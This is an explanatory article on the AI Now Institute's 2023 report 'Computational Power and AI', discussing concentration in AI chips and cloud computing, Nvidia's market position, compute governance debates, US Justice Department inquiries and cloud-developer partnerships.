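# "Computational Power and AI": the AI Now Institute's 2023 report on who controls AI computing

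## The report, its authors and what it means by compute

*Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, is an explainer on compute, meaning the chips, software and data-centre equipment that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, published it on 27 September 2023. Vipra and Myers West argue that a few companies control compute at several stages of its production and supply, and that this gives them power over the rest of the AI industry. These companies include Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power as cloud services. The report is nearly fifty pages long and ends with policy proposals, including a rule to separate cloud companies from AI model development.

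### Origin and authors

The report grew out of a submission to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. In 2023 the FTC invited comments on the business practices of cloud companies, including the effect of AI on competition among them. Vipra and Myers West (2023) replied on 21 June with *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, which argued that concentration in cloud computing and the growth of AI reinforce each other. They asked the agency to consider structural measures against the largest cloud companies, to act against restrictive licences and the bundling of products, and to clarify whether cloud companies may train AI models on their users' data. The submission drew on research Vipra was leading at AI Now. The September report covers the same topics at greater length, with more on chip manufacturing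 and governments' industrial policies.

AI Now was founded in 2017 and accepts no money from corporate donors. One of its aims is to reverse the consolidation of power in very few companies, so the report takes a position as well as introducing its subject. Myers West, then AI Now's managing director, had previously been a senior adviser on AI at the FTC, the agency that received the June submission. Vipra was a research fellow at AI Now and had also worked with the economist Anton Korinek on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own uses. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the costs of building such models push the market towards a small number of producers. That paper appeared three weeks before the AI Now report, which cites it to support its central claim.

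### What counts as compute

People in the industry use the word "compute" in three senses, as Vipra and Myers West explain. It can mean an amount of calculation, as in the compute that a company needs to train a model. It can mean hardware alone. Often it means a stack, a set of layers that work only in combination:

1. chips, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel;
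2. software that lets programmers use these specialised chips, such as Nvidia's CUDA;
3. programming languages for a particular field, which engineers can tune for machine learning;
4. data management software;
5. data-centre infrastructure, such as the cabling, servers and cooling equipment that allow thousands of chips to work together.

The broad sense of compute matters to the argument about power because control of one layer can protect a firm's position in another. A company that designs a fast chip, for example, has little to sell to AI developers if the software layer is missing.

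Engineers measure the amount of compute in floating point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform per second, or FLOP/s.

In a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after GPU of that year, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, and they assume that a chip achieves 30 per cent of its peak in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 67 billion seconds, or more than 2,000 years, to train GPT-4. Ten thousand H100s would need about 78 days. At the paper's price of $5.60 an hour for each chip, the training would cost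 roughly $100 million.

Chips run below their peak speed largely because they have to wait for data. Each chip has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips, and these connections have improved more slowly than calculating speed. Between Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, calculating speed rose more than sixfold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, rose by a factor of only 1.65. A large number of good chips without fast connections is therefore a poor substitute for a well-built data centre.

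Developers need compute to train a model and then to run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. One answer costs very little, but a popular chatbot produces hundreds of millions of them, and the total can exceed the cost of training. Vipra and Myers West had little data on inference costs because companies treat them as a commercial secret. They cite one large cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent 3 to 4.5 per cent of their computing infrastructure budgets on training and 4 to 4.5 per cent on inference. A start-up that has paid for training therefore still depends on its compute supplier for as long as people use its product.

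### From chip design to AI model

A chip passes through several industries before an AI developer can use it. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits with specialised software, and a fabrication company manufactures the chip. In 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was the only firm able to make Nvidia's H100, and it also made the high-end chips of rival designer AMD. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Other plants cut the silicon wafers into separate chips, then test and package them. Data-centre operators connect the finished chips in large clusters, cloud companies rent out time on the clusters, and developers use that time to train and run models.

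Entry is expensive at most of these stages. According to figures that Vipra and Myers West collected, a fabrication plant cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. They also cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, of which only 325 to 1,400 could house a cluster big enough to count as an AI supercomputer.

The degree of control differs by stage, and Vipra and Myers West are not always careful about the differences. ASML has a true monopoly. In fabrication, they credit TSMC with 70 to 80 per cent of revenue from the most advanced chips and place Samsung and Intel about a year behind. But they write in one passage that both Samsung and TSMC were producing 3-nanometre chips, and in another that only TSMC could. Cloud computing is an oligopoly, in which three large companies compete with one another and with smaller firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

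### The shortage of 2023

Vipra and Myers West wrote during a severe shortage of AI chips, and much of their evidence comes from it. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2023 listed GPU supply as a business risk for the first time, according to Fung (2023) in *The big bottleneck for AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that "the less people that use the tool, the better". Microsoft was reportedly rationing hardware among its teams. CoreWeave, a small cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral.

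Behind the shortage lay a long rise in demand. Vipra and Myers West take their figures from Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found in *Compute Trends across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used in the largest models had doubled about every 9.9 months since 2015. That amounts to growth of about 2.3 times a year. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, hardware improves by only about 1.4 times a year. Developers had to close the gap by buying more chips. (Compute in ordinary-sized models doubled even faster, every 5.7 months, but the largest models used about a hundred times as much to begin with.)

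Vipra and Myers West think this shows the harm of concentration. The analysts whom Fung interviewed gave a simpler explanation. Demand for AI had grown further and faster than anyone had predicted, and chip companies could not get enough silicon interposers, the parts that join a processor to its memory. An industry with many competitors might also have run short, since new factories take years to build. But concentration lets a few companies decide who has to wait. TSMC can choose whose chips to make first, and Vipra and Myers West had pointed out in June that a cloud company with its own AI models has a reason to keep scarce chips for those models or for firms in which it has invested.

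That discretion lasts only as long as the scarcity. Vipra called computing power "the constraint right now" in an interview on AI competition policy a week after the report came out, and some of Fung's experts expected the shortage to ease within two or three years. A claim that control will last needs other evidence, such as customers' dependence on one company's software or long contracts between cloud companies and AI developers.

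### The thesis

Vipra and Myers West's main claim is that compute is "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain" by one or a few firms. They say this affects who can build AI, what kind of AI gets built and who profits.

"Computational Power and AI" observes that a new company can rarely afford its own infrastructure, so it has to obtain credits or a contract from a large cloud company or build its product on another firm's model. The owners of the infrastructure can therefore profit whichever start-up succeeds, by charging for access.

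The claim about the kind of AI is less obvious. It draws on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research wins because it happens to suit the available hardware and software. Deep neural networks, the technique behind today's models, languished for years until chips could run them well. Vipra and Myers West add that companies that have spent heavily on data centres also have a commercial motive, since they earn a return on them when AI requires a great deal of compute. Myers West later said it was "not for nothing" that the industry had settled on large-scale models while cloud companies dominated the leading laboratories.

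A competing explanation is that larger models worked better, and the report accepts that size goes with capability. The cloud companies' interest in scale may have strengthened a trend that technical results had started, but the report does not separate the two influences.

### Two meanings of "chokepoint"

Writers on AI policy often call Nvidia, TSMC and ASML chokepoints, but they mean different things by the term. AI Now uses it mainly to mean a private company's control over something its rivals and customers need and cannot get elsewhere. This control lets the company raise prices, favour its own products or decide whom to serve.

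Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the AI start-up Inflection AI, used the word "chokepoint" differently in September 2023. He told the Financial Times that Nvidia's chips were "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the United States could impose rules on everyone else in AI. Gordon (2023) reports in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption* that Suleyman wanted Washington to require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept at least the commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Those companies, including Inflection, had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Suleyman thought ordinary AI legislation was very unlikely in the United States, which helps to explain why he wanted to impose rules through one company's sales.

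Five months later, Sastry and colleagues made a general argument that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, they argue, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can use to its full capacity at a time. Large clusters are also hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips in them. Concentration strengthens all of these advantages, because a regulator has only a few companies to deal with. Governments could therefore see who is building powerful models, steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules against reckless developers. Possible measures include an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large training runs. Sastry and colleagues present these as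 options and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

Both camps recognize that whoever controls the supply of compute can refuse it to buyers who have nowhere else to go. They differ on who does the refusing and why. A cloud company that also sells AI models has a commercial reason to disadvantage a rival, while a government that tells a chip company to turn away dangerous customers acts, at least in principle, under law and for public safety. AI Now would welcome a new competitor in chips, but a regulator who relies on Nvidia's cooperation has to see that competitor as another company to supervise, and perhaps as a way around the rules.

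This conflict is smaller than it first appears. If a law forced Amazon to stop developing AI models, Amazon would still be one of three dominant cloud companies, and a regulator could still work through it. The researchers don't divide neatly into two sides either. Vipra and Korinek acknowledged that concentration might have a safety benefit, since a company with few competitors is under less pressure to release products quickly and neglect safety research.

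Sastry and colleagues call the governance of compute "a double-edged sword" that could also "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". A state with authority over large clusters would control an increasingly important economic and political resource, and corporations might try to use that authority for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing and attach procedural safeguards to any controls. They are less worried than AI Now about private power. They write that existing providers do not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, though they may in future. This does not address commercial advantage, which is Vipra and Myers West's main concern.

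Control over chip sales may also give the United States less leverage than advocates hoped. The country had already barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China in 2022. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread. This matters much more for Suleyman's proposal than for AI Now's complaint, because Nvidia still makes the sale when a middleman gets its chips to China despite the government's controls.

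## Why Nvidia leads the market for AI chips

Vipra and Myers West attribute Nvidia's lead to faster chips, software that programmers already know, the profits to keep improving that software, and a close relationship with TSMC, which makes the chips. The software advantage is likely to last longer than the speed advantage, because a rival can match a fast chip in a generation or two, but replacing all the code people have written for Nvidia's hardware would take longer.

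### Faster chips

In 2023 only three companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, designed state-of-the-art GPUs, and AMD and Intel were at least a year behind Nvidia. Vipra and Myers West report that Nvidia advertised its H100 as nine times faster than its A100 for training models and up to thirty times faster for running them. They also cite lower figures from MosaicML, an AI company that trained its own language models, which reported that the H100 was about 2.3 times faster for training and 3.5 times faster for running models.

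MosaicML's figures are probably closer to the gains most buyers got. Its training figure lies between the H100's small gain in memory bandwidth and its much larger gain in calculating speed, as expected if the chip often has to wait for data. Even a gain of 2.3 times is a large commercial advantage, because a developer with H100s could finish a training run in five weeks, while a competitor with the same number of A100s would need more than eleven.

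Much older chips are a poor way around the shortage. The report cites a 2020 estimate that the most advanced AI chips are 33 times as cost-effective as AI chips from older production lines. The older chips take longer and use more electricity for the same work.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Over the years, developers have built many libraries on top of CUDA. These collections of ready-made code handle tasks such as making better use of a chip's memory, so an AI team can get good performance without writing everything itself. A team that switches to another company's chips has to find or write replacements for the libraries, and its engineers have to learn how the new hardware behaves.

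Nvidia's advantage is self-reinforcing. Programmers learn CUDA because most AI developers use Nvidia chips, and the libraries they write make the chips more attractive to other developers. Nvidia's size also lets it spend more on software than its rivals can, including on libraries for particular industries.

Vipra and Myers West expect switching costs to be "at least moderately high" even once a rival offers comparable software. They give no figure, but they cite experts on US export controls who thought that losing CUDA would be harder for China to overcome than any other part of the restrictions.

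CUDA probably locks in small developers more than the few large companies that buy the most chips. The report notes that companies such as OpenAI, which already write some of their own software, would find it easier to switch to other chips. Google trained its PaLM models on chips it designed itself.

### The factories behind the chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said that "without TSMC, there would be no Nvidia today". Access to TSMC's factories is not enough to explain Nvidia's lead over AMD, because TSMC also makes AMD's best chips. It matters more as a barrier to newcomers, who have to compete with established customers for space on TSMC's production lines.

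That barrier is higher if chip designers can't use a manufacturer other than TSMC, but the report is inconsistent about whether Samsung also makes 3-nanometre chips. One passage says both companies were making them, with "varying success", so perhaps Samsung could make such chips but not reliably in large numbers.

A new manufacturer is unlikely to appear soon, because it would need $20 billion for a factory and machines that only ASML sells. Vipra and Myers West also cite estimates that fabrication costs were growing by 11 per cent a year and chip design costs by 24 per cent, while the semiconductor market grew by only 7 per cent. The report warns that even a single company serving the whole market may soon be unable to recover its costs. However, these growth rates come from a 2020 study, and the AI boom has since brought chipmakers a great deal of new revenue.

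More recent figures show that these stages remain highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
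| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100 per cent | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, about 90 per cent | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | three companies, 74 per cent | 2,030 |

Akimitsu argues that US competition law cannot reach the most concentrated of these stages because they are in other countries. Nvidia is American, so US enforcers can target it much more easily than TSMC or ASML.

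### What a cluster costs

In 2023, a server with eight H100 GPUs cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs 1,250 of these servers, which would cost roughly $375 million to $500 million, excluding buildings and power.

Few start-ups have that much money, and most would not need to own a cluster. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues used, $5.60 per chip per hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $1.3 million a day. A developer would have to use them continuously for nine to twelve months before the rent matched the purchase price of the servers, so anyone planning a single training run of two or three months is better off renting from a cloud company.

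Chip prices also matter more to AI developers than the prices of most other inputs. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics, that a 1 per cent rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by 1 per cent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Chipmakers cannot do without the metal gallium, but they would hardly notice a higher price because it makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost. But the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Vipra and Myers West, found AI companies spending more than 80 per cent of their capital on compute. If compute makes up a similar share of their costs, a 10 per cent rise in its price raises those costs by about 8 per cent. Nvidia's position can therefore hurt developers through high prices even when there is no shortage of chips.

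### How Nvidia used the shortage

Nvidia had more orders for H100s than it could fill, so it had to choose among its customers. Some observers noticed that it gave its largest allocations to small cloud companies and limited supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all developing their own AI chips.

CoreWeave, a start-up that had mined cryptocurrency, gained the most from this. Nvidia gave it early access to H100s in November 2022 and then invested $100 million in it. By June 2023 Microsoft, one of the three largest cloud companies, had signed a deal potentially worth billions of dollars to rent GPUs from CoreWeave because it had the chips. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion that August. The report says in one place that the company pledged its chips as security and in another that it pledged Nvidia's investment. The chips are more plausible, since $100 million could hardly have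 secured a loan 23 times as large.

Nvidia also entered the cloud business. It persuaded Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers in their data centres by promising them H100s. It then rented this capacity to AI developers at a premium as DGX Cloud, together with some ready-made models. This put Nvidia in competition with the three companies for their own customers. Amazon did not take part.

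Vipra and Myers West think Nvidia wanted more competition among cloud companies, partly to lower its own costs and partly to make it harder for the big three to move into chip design. Nvidia used its power over chips to create rivals to those three, which gave a start-up looking for compute in 2023 more suppliers to choose from. This complicates the idea that the chokepoints all strengthen one another. But a start-up that rented from CoreWeave instead of Amazon still depended on Nvidia, as did CoreWeave itself.

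### The challengers

AMD came closest to Nvidia on hardware. Its MI200 chip reportedly beat the A100 on many measures, and its memory bandwidth was comparable to the H100's. But AMD's programming software, ROCm, could do much less than CUDA. MosaicML had written software that brought AMD's chips close to the performance of Nvidia's, though Vipra and Myers West did not know whether it would work as well on AMD's newest chips or on very large models.

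By October 2026, AMD had made deals worth billions of dollars with several AI laboratories and cloud companies, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language article based largely on Reuters' reporting. Evidently, AMD's software no longer deters large buyers.

Intel was further behind. Its Gaudi2 chip supposedly outperformed the A100 but could not compete with the H100. The start-up Cerebras built its processor, memory and connections on one very large piece of silicon, which gave the chip 10,000 times the A100's bandwidth. A Cerebras system cost $2 million to $3 million, the price of 200 to 300 A100s, but according to the report it was likely to be cost-efficient for developers of very large models.

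Other challengers competed with CUDA. PyTorch, which Meta developed and then handed to the Linux Foundation, lets programmers write models that can run on many kinds of chip, although it is not tuned to any one of them. OpenAI said that Triton, its open-source alternative to CUDA, was more efficient. In 2023 Triton ran only on Nvidia's GPUs, so developers who used it instead of CUDA still needed Nvidia's chips.

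The cloud companies' custom AI chips were a more serious threat, because these companies were also among Nvidia's biggest customers. Google used its tensor processing units (TPUs) for its PaLM and Gemini models, and the AI companies Anthropic and Midjourney used them too. Amazon had its own chips for training and inference, and Microsoft planned to release one in 2024. Google has continued to invest in custom chips, and 鲍 names its work with the chip company Broadcom as one of the main challenges to Nvidia in 2026.

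These chips would not necessarily make AI developers more independent. Some AI companies were reluctant to use them in 2023 because they feared being tied to one cloud provider. A developer who switches from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs rented from Google comes to depend on a supplier that also sells cloud services and competing AI models.

None of this had ended Nvidia's dominance by 2025. Akimitsu reports that a single firm, which can only be Nvidia, supplied about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, chips that speed up AI calculations. The figure's date is not entirely clear, because the paper's text attributes it to a study from 2021, while the note to its table calls it an analysts' estimate for 2025. If the figure is right, the market scores at least 7,396 on the concentration index, about four times the level that US agencies consider high. Even so, market share may overstate Nvidia's hold, because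 sales figures can leave out chips that companies like Google make for their own use.

### The Justice Department's inquiries

Another challenger is Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it would license Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still sell its technology to others. The deal was worth $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

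The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review, and has sent the company a formal request for information. Reuters reports that the department could impose a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why a case would be hard to win. Companies have to report large mergers, which the government can block, but a licence and some new hires look like ordinary business. The legal test is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and on paper Groq remains independent. The department would have to show that the deal still worked as a merger. The strongest evidence would probably be that Groq, without its founder and other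 senior staff, could no longer compete as it had.

A second inquiry concerns Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. Officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to harm rivals, according to Stan. Nvidia would not comment on the inquiry. It has said that Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud companies, and that nobody will need the site to use Nvidia's computing systems, as EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports.

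Both inquiries are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, and SchedMD, whose software schedules jobs on supercomputers. Officials are reportedly also asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who agreed to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia was using its control over scarce GPUs to win sales in markets where it faces more competition.

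The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law. According to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), as of 29 October 2026 the department had not publicly challenged Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or announced a "second request", the demand for further documents that opens an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

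## How control of cloud computing gives power over AI models

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, and Vipra and Myers West argue that this gives the cloud companies power over the market for AI models. The argument is spread across their report, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that wants to compete in large-scale AI models needs ever more compute.
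2. Only a few companies can supply it.
3. Those companies also sell AI models, or own stakes in companies that do, and they gain by favouring them.
4. Power over compute therefore carries over into the market for models.

A cloud company might favour its partner by giving it a discount, letting it jump the queue for scarce chips or displaying its models more prominently in an online store.

A cloud company that refuses to rent computing power to an AI developer loses the profit on that developer's rent, *M*. The model business it favours gains extra profit, *G*, from having one fewer rival, and the cloud company receives a share *s* of that gain. Refusing pays only if *s* × *G* is greater than *M*. If the cloud company owns the model business outright, *s* = 1, but if it has a 10 per cent stake, *G* must be more than ten times *M*. If the developer can rent elsewhere, *G* is close to zero,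 so refusing doesn't pay unless there are few suppliers. In a shortage, *M* is close to zero because another customer will rent the same chips at the same price.

### The deals of 2023

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best example of this argument. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which trained and ran its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft built its first AI supercomputers for OpenAI alone. It also had the exclusive right to sell its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models, so it profited both when OpenAI rented servers and when other businesses bought access to the models.

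Anthropic had two such backers. Google paid $300 million for a stake of about 10 per cent and became Anthropic's "preferred" cloud provider. Two days before the AI Now report came out, news broke that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Google was also building competing models at DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. According to Vipra and Myers West, the cost of compute was the main reason DeepMind sold itself and OpenAI took outside investment.

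Amazon also ran a marketplace called Bedrock, where cloud customers could use models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Stability AI and Amazon itself. Vipra and Myers West compare it to an app store, whose owner can charge sellers for access and steer buyers towards its own products. Albrecht and Manne (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argue that Bedrock helps competition by giving smaller companies a wide choice of models. These views can both be true, because a start-up gains customers through Bedrock that it could not reach alone, but then depends on Amazon to keep them.

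Some start-ups considered the risk of favouritism when they chose a cloud supplier. Oracle had only 5 per cent of the cloud market, but it attracted AI companies such as Character.ai and Adept. It offered credits worth several hundred thousand dollars, and its cabling between GPUs made its service faster and cheaper than its rivals'. Some customers also liked that Oracle did not compete with them, although it had reportedly considered building its own language model. Their choice is good evidence that developers took the risk seriously, but it also shows that they could still avoid it in 2023.

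### Does competing require ever more compute?

In 2023 Vipra and Myers West saw few signs that companies were seriously trying to replace very large models with smaller ones. Stanford researchers had tried a promising shortcut by training a small Meta model on the outputs of OpenAI's technology. The result, Alpaca, seemed almost as capable as ChatGPT, but later research found that such imitation models had learned the larger model's style more than its abilities. Starting from a bigger model closed the gap, but adding more imitation data did not.

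But the report also contains contrary evidence. OpenAI estimated that training a model to the standard of 2012 took 44 times less compute in 2020 than it had in 2012. Better algorithms contributed more to this progress than better chips, since Moore's law alone would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11 over the same period.

This kind of efficiency became front-page news in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading American ones. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, on which the new model was based, at about $5.6 million, compared with the estimate of roughly $100 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure assumes that each GPU rents for $2 an hour, and it covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

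By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only months behind the leading models. Their makers had little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. Yet Akimitsu reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users may care more about price than most people do.

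The leading developers have nonetheless kept buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that the cost of training a model would rise from about $1 billion to $5 billion or $10 billion by 2025 and 2026.

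Both facts can be true because better algorithms make it cheaper to match last year's best model, while the leaders use the same algorithms with far more chips to build the next one. The premise therefore holds for companies that want the best model, but not for those content to be a few months behind. Competition from this second group limits what the leaders can charge, which weakens the argument.

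Even a cheap model takes compute to run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products to around a billion users. Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy, notes that the cost of running a model of given ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900, depending on the task, but heavy use of a popular product can cancel out that saving.

### How few suppliers are there?

For early 2023 Vipra and Myers West give Amazon 32 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 23 per cent and Google 10 per cent. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, these three shares come to:

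32² + 23² + 10² = 1,024 + 529 + 100 = 1,653

If no other company had more than Oracle's 5 per cent, the remaining 35 per cent of the market would add at most 7 × 5² = 175, bringing the total to 1,828. The market was therefore close to the US agencies' threshold of 1,800.

Albrecht and Manne used the same three market shares to calculate concentration scores ranging from 1,706 to 2,462. Their top figure treats dozens of small companies as a single firm, so it is certainly too high. They called the market only "moderately concentrated" because the threshold for a highly concentrated market was then 2,500. The agencies lowered it to 1,800 in December 2023.

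The cloud market has since become less concentrated on this measure, and Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,410 for 2025. The three leaders' combined share had hardly changed, at 63 per cent, so the index must have fallen mainly because they had become more equal in size. Akimitsu argues that public debate about concentration is focused on the wrong part of the supply chain, since earlier stages, such as chip packaging and lithography, score far higher. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, but Nvidia's estimated share alone implies one of at least 7,396.

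But general cloud revenue is an imperfect guide to AI compute. It includes storage, databases and website hosting, which many companies can provide, whereas few can offer thousands of connected GPUs. Akimitsu acknowledges this and calls the cloud figure a proxy for computing capacity.

Ownership of AI chips is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 per cent. Ownership is probably no more concentrated than the cloud market. If the other four companies split their 46 per cent equally, the five companies' shares would give an index of only about 1,150, though unequal shares would raise it somewhat.

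A developer looking for a supplier has fewer choices than these ownership figures suggest. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses much of its compute for its own models, search engine and advertising. The closest figure for the rental market is an estimate, cited in a footnote to Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), that the three largest providers had around 75 per cent of the public cloud but perhaps 96 per cent of its new AI projects. Even if they shared those projects equally, the index would be 3 × 32² = 3,072, far above the line. The estimate counts projects regardless of size, so it is only a rough guide to who supplies the most compute.

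### The case that the cloud is competitive

Albrecht and Manne answered the same FTC inquiry as AI Now and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They point out that cloud companies compete with their customers' own servers as well as with one another. Dropbox, for example, left Amazon's cloud and built its own infrastructure. Amazon says it cut its prices 107 times between 2006 and 2021, and it cut them faster after Microsoft became a serious competitor in 2014. Netflix rents servers from Amazon even though Amazon has a rival video service.

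The Netflix example is relevant to AI because it shows that a cloud company can prefer the fees a rival pays to the benefits of hurting it. The evidence on prices is less relevant because it mostly concerns storage and ordinary computing. Albrecht and Manne themselves cite research showing that cloud GPU prices had not fallen at Amazon since at least 2017 or at Google since at least 2019. They also argue that renting helps small developers. Buying the 2,048 GPUs behind Meta's largest language model would have cost more than $20 million, while renting them for the training run would have cost about $2.4 million. This saving is a good argument for cloud computing, but it also explains why developers depend on it.

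Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, commissioned a newer study from Copenhagen Economics and chose the research question, though the consultancy says the findings are its own. The study counted more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI. In a survey by Google Cloud, 93 per cent of developers and users of AI models had more than one source of compute. The hourly rent for GPUs popular in AI work fell from a peak of $8 in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. The consultancy concluded that regulation might be premature.

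The fall in rental prices is the strongest part of this case, since suppliers with firm control of a market do not usually let prices drop by three-quarters in a year. It suggests that much of the cloud companies' power in 2023 came from the GPU shortage. The number of providers is much weaker evidence. Copenhagen Economics could not establish how many of them were real substitutes for one another, and a company with a few hundred GPUs cannot train a leading model. Epoch AI's ownership figures also show that the five largest companies gained share while these new providers were entering the market.

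### What the cloud companies get from their partners

In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google is the only one of the three big cloud companies with a leading model of its own. Amazon and Microsoft also have internal laboratories, but these appear to be much less advanced than Google's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Owning a lot of compute has not been enough to produce a leading model.

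Amazon and Microsoft have instead gained their position in AI models by investing in AI developers. The best public evidence on these deals comes from the FTC, whose technology staff used the agency's legal powers to obtain internal documents from all five companies involved. The sums below come from public reports up to January 2025.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
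|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer spends a large part of the money on that company's servers. Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. One cloud company said it was taking little risk, because if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the servers to somebody else or use them itself.

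The contracts also gave the cloud companies partial control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat. At least one contract effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. This protects the cloud company's sales, because the developer can't offer its best model only to customers who buy directly from it.

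Access to information may matter more in the long run, because a developer that shares it with a cloud company is helping a possible competitor. One cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. At least one described its partnership as a "bridge" until it could build a competitive model itself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". But in another case, executives agreed that there was little point in paying for both a partner's models and their own.

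In the study, FTC staff warned that the partnerships might make a cloud company more likely to limit other developers' access to compute, but they did not report that this had happened. They examined only three partnerships, all with favoured developers, and made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. A test of favouritism would have to compare what partners pay for compute and how long they wait for it with what other developers pay and how long they wait.

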